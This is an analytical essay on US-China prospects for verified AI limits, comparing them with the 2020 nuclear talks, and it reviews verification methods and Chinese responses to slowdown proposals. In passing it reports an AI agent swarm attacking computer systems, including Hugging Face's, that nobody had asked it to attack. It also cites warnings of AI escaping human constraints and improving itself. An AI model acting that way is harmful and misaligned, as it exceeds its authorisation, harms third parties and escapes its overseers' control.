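In a simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, a secret buildup has a 20% chance of succeeding before the next check. Attempting it uses resources worth 1 unit, success would be worth 40, and staying in the agreement is worth 10. The expected gain from cheating is 7 (20% of 40, minus 1). The cheater loses the 10 if the buildup succeeds, because the other side then sees it, or if inspectors discover it first. To deter cheating, the chance of that loss must be at least 70%. Success accounts for 20 percentage points, so inspectors must catch at least 62.5% of the attempts that have not yet succeeded (50 of the remaining 80 points).

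If inspections good enough to catch half of attempted buildups would endanger the inspected country, the two sides cannot agree. But if a successful buildup were worth only 20, inspectors would need to catch just 12.5% of attempts, and an agreement would be possible.

Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in several arms races. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside the other's territory.

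The theory fits China in 2020 well. Warheads are small and hard to count from outside, so inspectors would have needed access to Chinese military sites that held other secrets. Washington also had reason to want especially close inspections of China, because 300 hidden warheads would have doubled China's arsenal but added only 5% to America's. China would therefore have had to reveal more than the United States, and it had more to fear from doing so. Tong Zhao's proposed ceiling on launchers would have been easier to check, since satellites can count silos and bombers, though trucks that carry missiles are harder to find.

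But a government that doesn't want an agreement can also complain about spying. In early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and Washington asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would tolerate, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. American and Chinese officials never got as far as bargaining over inspections in 2020, so nobody can know whether secrecy would have been the deciding issue.

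### Foreign inspectors and visitors in China

China accepts inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), members can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse, though no country has yet used this power. Inspectors may also interview a facility's staff. Just before defending nuclear secrecy, Fu gave a speech calling for new negotiations on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. China also hosts monitoring stations for the nuclear test ban.

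These examples show that Beijing has no general objection to verification. They also fit Coe and Vaynman's theory, because a chemical plant or a seismic station reveals little about where China keeps its warheads. A short-notice inspection could in principle reach a missile base, but that has never happened.

China has even let Americans into its nuclear test site at Lop Nur. In 1982 it admitted Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who walked through the tunnels and, with his hosts' permission, took rock samples home for Los Alamos to analyze. Five more Americans visited in 1990, and the Chinese knew that only two were full-fledged weapons scientists. The other three had links to American intelligence. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, describes both visits in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026).

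The American visitors learned about the tunnels' depth and geology, which later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). This was the kind of leak that Coe and Vaynman describe. China was weaker then than in 2020 but let the Americans in anyway, apparently because its scientists wanted to learn from them.

When a Chinese delegation asked in 1994 for a reciprocal visit to the American test site in Nevada, the Energy Department refused. The exchanges collapsed after the Cox Report's spying allegations in 1999. Visits could also miss a great deal. In October 1994, Hecker was a guest of China's weapons laboratory in Mianyang and did not know that it conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur that same week.

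Such visits may be possible again. On 6 October 2026, CNN reported that the Trump administration was pushing for them (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026). The two sides had discussed visits to American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA (*US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites*, 2026). The Chinese news site 观察者网 adds that they had also discussed test sites, and that the conversations were informal and held mainly around P5 meetings (*美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性*, 2026).

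Chinese officials denied to the Arms Control Association that China had proposed the visits. They may have wanted to avoid looking eager, or CNN's source may have been wrong. Their denial doesn't mean that China rejects the idea. 观察者网 notes that in March China showed diplomats from nearly 20 countries around the 816 nuclear plant in Chongqing. That plant is retired, however, and probably has few secrets left. A visit to a working weapons laboratory would be much better evidence that China's attitude has changed.

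### What AI inspectors would learn

Nuclear inspections are most dangerous for the weaker country, because they could help a stronger one aim its weapons. AI inspections could instead help the weaker country copy the stronger one's technology. Which country risks more depends on what the inspectors check.

| Check | What the inspector learns | Secrets at risk | Who has more to lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
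| Counting chips | How many chips a country has, and where | Smuggling routes, factory output | China |
| Inspecting data centers | How operators connect and use their chips | Military and intelligence work on the same site | Probably the United States |
| Checking training runs | How a company trained a model | Algorithms, data and the model itself | The United States |
| Questioning staff | Whether anyone is hiding a project | Whatever the staff know | China |

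**Counting chips** is the least intrusive of these for most companies. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) propose tracking every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center. They think this is feasible because few companies can make the parts. TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make high-bandwidth memory.

Existing chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole and could not fully trace the remaining 3.36 million.

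China would probably object to a full count of chips before the United States did. Much of the American total is already public, while a Chinese inventory would expose smuggled chips, and Washington could then close the smuggling routes. Inspectors at SMIC would also learn how many usable chips it produces, which would help American officials design tighter export controls. Koopmanschap and Barten propose halting production at any factory that inspectors cannot track, so under their plan China could not keep inspectors out of SMIC and continue making chips there.

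*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests checking a chip's location remotely by timing its responses to trusted servers, and rates this method as not invasive. Beijing might disagree. In 2020 Fu was promoting a Chinese initiative against "backdoors" in technology products, and an American-made chip that reports its location could look like a backdoor.

**Inspecting data centers** becomes more important as a limit on training compute gets stricter. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Assuming the same performance per chip as in the earlier Horinger estimate, a site of that size could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a little under a year, or one of 10²⁵ in five weeks. A cap of 10²⁵ would be much harder to check from space, because a site too small to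 find reliably could still reach it within months.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data center, and suggests this could be ready in less than two years. Inspectors would also install cameras inside to check that nobody adds, removes or modifies chips. Meters on the power supply would be less intrusive, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone are a weak check on hidden computing.

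Inspectors could learn much more than the number of chips, because the same machines may serve ordinary customers, the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Daley warns that monitoring could show which sites are used for national security work and how quickly a country could mobilize its compute. The United States would have more and larger sites to open, so the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies might object before any AI company did. China would also worry about its own military computing.

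Checking training runs would expose the most valuable commercial secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three technical approaches. Security features inside the chips could record the chips' activity, devices on the cables between chips could intercept the data, or a separate trusted computer could repeat parts of a declared run while sensors checked that no other large computation took place. Ideally, a company could prove that it had followed the rules without handing over its model. Scher suggests using AI to review a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it contains forbidden research.

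None of these inspection methods is ready for a treaty between rivals. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Daley points out that even a working system could leak information over time, because a series of compliance reports might reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments.

American companies would probably be the first to object to inspection because they have the most to lose. A rival that copied the file containing a model's weights, the numbers set during training, would have the model, whereas a country that stole a warhead design would still have to build the warhead. Chinese developers have less to hide because they already publish the weights of most of their models. They might still resist checks on their training data, which could show whether they had distilled American models.

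**Questioning staff** requires the least new technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to use, though they are unsure how well these would work against a determined government. Scher suggests anonymous reporting channels, financial rewards and asylum for whistleblowers' families. Beijing seems very unlikely to accept a program that pays Chinese citizens to report secret state projects to foreigners and helps their families leave. Washington would object too, but Coe and Vaynman expect monitoring to be riskier for governments that keep more secret.

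So the methods that are ready now are the hardest for China to accept, while those that might protect both sides' secrets still need years of work. The two countries could avoid some of the problem by limiting only what they can already see, such as the number of very large data centers, as the naval powers once limited battleships. Satellite images like those of Horinger can be taken without anyone's permission, but they can't show what a data center is training or who is renting its chips. A Chinese company could therefore stay within such a limit at home and train its largest models in Southeast Asia.

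## How China has answered AI proposals so far

China has not yet had to decide whether to admit AI inspectors, because the US government appears never to have offered it a binding reciprocal limit on frontier AI. Washington has proposed joint statements, talks and an emergency channel. It may also have made a private offer, but that would be surprising given what Trump says in public. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, he replied that "whoever wins AI, wins", ABC News reported. Leicht and Singer, two Carnegie Endowment researchers, saw no interest from him in slowing even American companies (*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, 2026).

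Proposals for real limits come from people outside government. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked Washington to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American research institute. IFP wants American officials to use their AI talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways to verify them. Other researchers have drafted full treaties that would cap the size of training runs.

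Beijing's reaction to such ideas is useful to know, but it does not reliably show how Beijing would answer a proposal from Washington. A company or research institute cannot lift export controls or promise that the United States will accept a matching limit.

### Statements and talks from 2023 to early 2026

The first AI proposal China signed came from Britain, not the United States. Britain invited China to its summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the resulting declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on understanding the risks. The declaration did not restrict anyone's AI, so China could sign it without giving anything up.

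China was more careful at the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024. It attended but did not sign the ministers' statement, which said governments would work to identify the point at which a model's risks become severe. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, did sign a separate set of company commitments there, promising not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below thresholds it would set itself.

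That same month, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI, which Biden and Xi had agreed to hold the previous November. The Americans wanted to exchange views on risk and had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology restrictions. Attending did not commit China to anything, and its delegation complained about the restrictions anyway. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China.

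The only rule that Xi and Biden agreed on is that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France declared in 2022 that humans would always control that decision, and American officials then pressed China and Russia to say the same. China did not do so at first. In September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a document on military AI from a summit in Seoul that called for human control over nuclear use, but China declined. Xi and Biden jointly affirmed the need for human control two months later in Lima.

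China would have given up as little by making the nuclear commitment in September as it did in November. It may have preferred to make the promise in a meeting between two presidents rather than alongside 60 governments, although the Seoul document also covered a good deal about other military uses of AI. According to the newsletter, the Geneva talks in May produced the Lima statement in November. If that is right, the talks did some good, though they looked like a failure at the time.

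The next summit on military AI met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 governments there, 35 signed a nonbinding declaration that humans must remain responsible for AI weapons and that armed forces should test the systems and train the people who use them. Neither China nor the United States signed. China had endorsed the first document in this series, in 2023, and the United States had endorsed the first two. Because the United States did not sign either, China's absence is weak evidence about China in particular. Still, Beijing does sometimes turn down rules that apply equally to everyone and would be easy to accept.

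### The agreement to talk in May 2026

When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, he and Xi agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks one of the visit's three most important achievements and expected them to begin within four to eight weeks. China's announcement did not describe their scope. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested in an interview before the visit that the two countries "check brakes before setting off" and hold a "race to the top" on safety.

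China gave up very little by agreeing to talk again, and Chinese specialists had been asking for talks. According to the AI Safety in China newsletter, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for new government talks in January, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February.

The newsletter also collected what Chinese specialists wanted from the dialogue. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University gave the most explicit terms. She said China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules for risk assessment or compliance that the United States had written alone. She wanted the two sides to exchange incident reports and testing methods, but only for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. She also warned against using safety to justify restricting open-source models or civilian AI in general, and against turning AI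 governance into a closed club of technological powers.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow topics on which the two countries clearly share a risk, such as a government mistaking an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, proposed extending the Lima statement to Britain, France and Russia, and working out in more detail how to assess and control the risks. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic.

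These are requests for equal treatment, which is what we would expect if China objected only to the terms in 2020. But none of the specialists suggested capping compute or model capabilities, and Cai's conditions would have protected Chinese open models from the kind of limit that might hurt China most.

### What Amodei proposed

The most ambitious proposal came from the head of Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September. Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

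His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

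Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and evaluators to confirm that they had. He was not asking anyone to stop training models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call for a slowdown.

Amodei treats China as a partner in the third step of the plan but seeks to hold it back elsewhere. He wrote that worldwide pacing would need Chinese cooperation, but also that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling, Chinese use of data centers abroad and distillation. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Global Times report reprinted by People's Daily, quotes his forecast that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

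Amodei's plan would have required China to give up a lot. He wanted to cut off its access to rented and smuggled chips, which by ChinaTalk's count make up about half of China's compute. China would also have had to slow its own laboratories at some point. It would have gained something from American laboratories slowing too, but Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. He gave no rate of progress that either country would have to respect. On the terms he described, the plan was less favorable to China than a simple freeze, which would at least have kept the gap from growing.

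Amodei combines a slowdown with chip controls because, in his view, American companies can slow down safely only if China does not overtake them in the meantime. The controls make it less likely that China will. He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down too. But the controls that make the plan acceptable in Washington also make it hard for Beijing to accept.

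### "Fearmongering" and the "Cold War playbook"

Many reports, including *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026), interpreted Guo Jiakun's 14 September remark about "fearmongering" as a rejection of the slowdown. Leicht and Singer did too.

Guo's words support less than that. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, the reporter asked him about American AI companies' claim that China's AI development threatens the United States. The Chinese phrase translated as "fearmongering" literally means spreading all kinds of threat narratives. So Guo was objecting to the description of China as a threat, and may not have been talking about the dangers of AI. The rest of his answer, in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), is a general appeal for "open and inclusive" development. The next day, when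 a reporter asked him directly about slowing down, he pointed to the United Nations and gave no clear answer.

State media were much blunter. A Global Times editorial called the essay "packed with containment provisions" and a "Cold War playbook" for AI. It said Amodei's real purpose was to hold back China's AI and keep China out of global governance, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Yet it accepted part of his premise, warning that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control of the technology.

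The Chinese experts the Global Times interviewed focused on the contradiction in the plan. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications analyst, pointed out that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow it down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian thought Amodei was protecting his company from cheaper Chinese models. She had recommended narrow cooperation with the United States four months earlier, so her reaction was hardly a refusal to discuss safety. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), went further. He said that companies which find it harder to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down, and predicted that none of them would really slow down.

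The rest of the Chinese government's view is less clear. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The Associated Press story carried by ABC News instead connects the ministry's complaints to the American accusation that Chinese companies had distilled American models. The ministry may have been responding to both the essay and the accusation, or Stan may have combined two separate stories.

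That same weekend, the minister of state security published his own essay about AI. Rao reports that the minister listed six main risks, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. He also called for China to speed up its system for preventing and managing AI risks. Chinese leaders evidently already think AI is dangerous, though their list of dangers differs from Amodei's.

### How the wording compares with 2020

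Both times, Chinese critics attacked the motive behind an American proposal. Fu Cong called three-way nuclear talks a "hoax" in July 2020, and the Global Times later called Amodei's essay a playbook. Otherwise, the official answers are less alike than they appear from the headlines.

| | Nuclear talks, 2019 and 2020 | Slowing AI, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who asked | The US government | The head of an American company |
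| Official answer | China "will not participate" | The UN should lead; no yes or no |
| Main reason | The gap between the arsenals | Hostile American descriptions of China |
| Condition for joining | The others come down to China's level | None stated |
| Harshest language | From officials | From state media |

For years, Chinese diplomats pointed out how few warheads China had. Guo did not make the same argument about chips, although China is far behind in them. This may be because a small arsenal fits China's claim to want only a minimum deterrent, while a compute shortage is a weakness Beijing hopes to overcome and would rather not advertise. Or perhaps nobody asked him for a reason, because no government had made an offer.

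Guo's vague answer left China more room to change its position than Fu's did. Singer thinks the reaction probably reflected the state of relations with the United States rather than a permanent position, and could change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. He may be right, but a government also risks nothing by answering vaguely when the person making the proposal cannot carry it out. And, as with the 2020 offer, almost any government in China's position would have dismissed the plan, because its sponsor expected it to widen the American lead.

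### The dialogue and the incident channel

Less than two weeks after Guo's remark, Xi visited Washington and the two governments agreed to cooperate on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), released late on 25 September, announced a US-China AI Dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese announcements, which are almost identical. Both governments say the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and neither mentions a limit, a standard or an inspection.

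Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese version of the text uses "AI" throughout.

This proposal came from the US government, so China's response to it is better evidence than the reaction to Amodei. Bessent had concentrated on the incident channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before. The channel required almost nothing of China. Berkowitz notes that the governments had not explained which incidents would justify using it or what each would have to tell the other. If an American model broke into a Chinese company's network, for example, Washington might have to warn Beijing promptly, or it might not have to tell Beijing anything.

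Ambassador Xie said the first session of the dialogue took place during Xi's visit. That was about four months after Trump and Xi agreed to it, twice Bessent's slower estimate. Xie said the November round would deal with preventing the misuse of AI. ChinaTechNews' *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026) quotes him as wanting the two countries to "jointly install guardrails and brakes" instead of running an arms race.

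Xie also objected to American restrictions in the interview. He warned against an "iron curtain" around AI and called technological decoupling a recipe for risk. His best example was the July attack on Hugging Face, which the company stopped with the help of an open model from China. Xie took this as proof that openness does not create insecurity. One helpful model doesn't prove that, since criminals can download the same models, but Xie was able to cite an American accident in response to a US argument about safety.

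McGuire had predicted that China would accept regular talks and try to bring export controls into them. Xie came close to this in his interview, though he did not make easier access to chips a condition of the dialogue. China had already joined without any public promise of looser controls, and while Trump was playing down the dangers. At the Washington summit, it was Xi who said that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

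The quick agreement makes it hard to read Guo's remark as a refusal to deal with the United States on AI. Amodei, whose proposal China had dismissed in mid-September, welcomed the channel it accepted late that month. But he had wanted both countries to build AI more slowly, which is a different kind of commitment from the channel's only requirement, that they have a contact to call.

### Shenzhen, Qiushi and "Development is paramount"

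Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day of the three-way declaration on nuclear risks. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke reported both versions in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America pointed out that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement.

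If Bessent's description is accurate, China has gone well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only the use of nuclear weapons. It would also have accepted from Trump something close to the principle it did not sign in Spain in February. But an unwritten promise is easy to reinterpret, and "take part" could mean anything from approving each strike to supervising a system that chooses its own targets. Chinese officials have not publicly confirmed the promise.

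Chinese warnings about AI grew stronger that month. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. China's premier, Li Qiang, had earlier warned that the world risked "losing control" of technologies like AI if governments regulated them too slowly, according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control*.

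Even so, some prominent Chinese advisers do not want AI development to slow down. On 2 December, a panel at a conference in Hong Kong discussed essays that Amodei and Altman had published on 30 November. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy. He opposed restrictions that hinder AI "simply because of one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the South China Morning Post's 3 December report of the discussion.

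Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and market forces, rather than a few chief executives, should set the pace. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped companies from building better aircraft. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, was more worried, saying the leading companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the boundaries they had set for it.

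This time the American proposals would have required China to give up much less. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeats that the United States should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", but most of the essay outlines American legislation. Faisal mentions a proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities. Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and Altman said that OpenAI had slowed down as well. This contradicted Ma Jihua's prediction, made about ten weeks earlier, that no company would really slow down.

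Chinese developers could use these delays to catch up, so Gao's answer is harder to explain as a complaint about unequal terms. He said that development comes first, and didn't say that China would slow down if its rivals gave up more. His answer is the clearest support so far for McGuire's view that China will not accept limits while it thinks it can catch up.

Gao did make an exception for systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, which he would restrict. This overlaps with Amodei's November principles, which include "speed limits" to prevent AI from taking over the whole job of improving itself. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist at Tsinghua, and other Chinese and Western scientists had already signed a statement in Beijing that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A rule of conduct against fully automated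 AI research might therefore find supporters in China who would reject any general slowdown.

The Hong Kong panelists were advisers and academics speaking at a conference, although *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) presents them as Chinese leaders turning down the proposal. Gao's opinion is important because he sits on the national committee, but the Foreign Ministry has not adopted his phrase.

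### Which predictions came true

The table compares these cases with the three views of the 2020 refusal. People who think the nuclear case has little bearing on AI don't use it to forecast, so their column shows only where one would expect the two countries to cooperate because of shared dangers.

| Proposal | China refuses limits while behind | China refuses unequal terms | The nuclear case says little | What happened |
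| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes, no limit involved | Yes | Cooperation likely | Signed |
| Geneva talks, 2024 | Yes, with complaints about export controls | Yes, with the same complaints | Cooperation likely | Attended and complained; no second round |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Yes, because it is cheap | Yes, because it is equal | No forecast | Agreed, after declining a similar text |
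| Military AI declaration, February 2026 | Probably yes | Probably yes | No forecast | Neither country signed |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Cooperation likely | Agreed |
| Amodei's global slowdown, September 2026 | No | No | No forecast | State media attacked it; the government did not give a direct answer |
| American slowdown proposals, November 2026 | No | Uncertain | No forecast | Leading advisers rejected slowing down |

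Most of the cases fit at least two views. The proposals China accepted required little of it and had equal terms, so they don't show which of the two it cared about. Amodei's September plan doesn't settle this either, because it required a lot of China and had unequal terms. The military AI declaration fits neither of the first two views very well, and the American refusal to sign makes it even harder to interpret.

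The two-year gap after Geneva is weak evidence against the view that shared dangers will bring the two governments together. The gap ended after more capable models had appeared, which suggests that the dangers may have to become fairly obvious first. Chinese researchers at a leading foreign policy institute in Beijing cited one of those models, Anthropic's Mythos, the week the two presidents agreed to talk.

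Only Gao's remarks in December clearly support one view over another, and he was not speaking for the government. Beijing's answer to a proposal for an equal limit on training runs would be far more informative, but someone with the authority to bind the United States would have to make that proposal.
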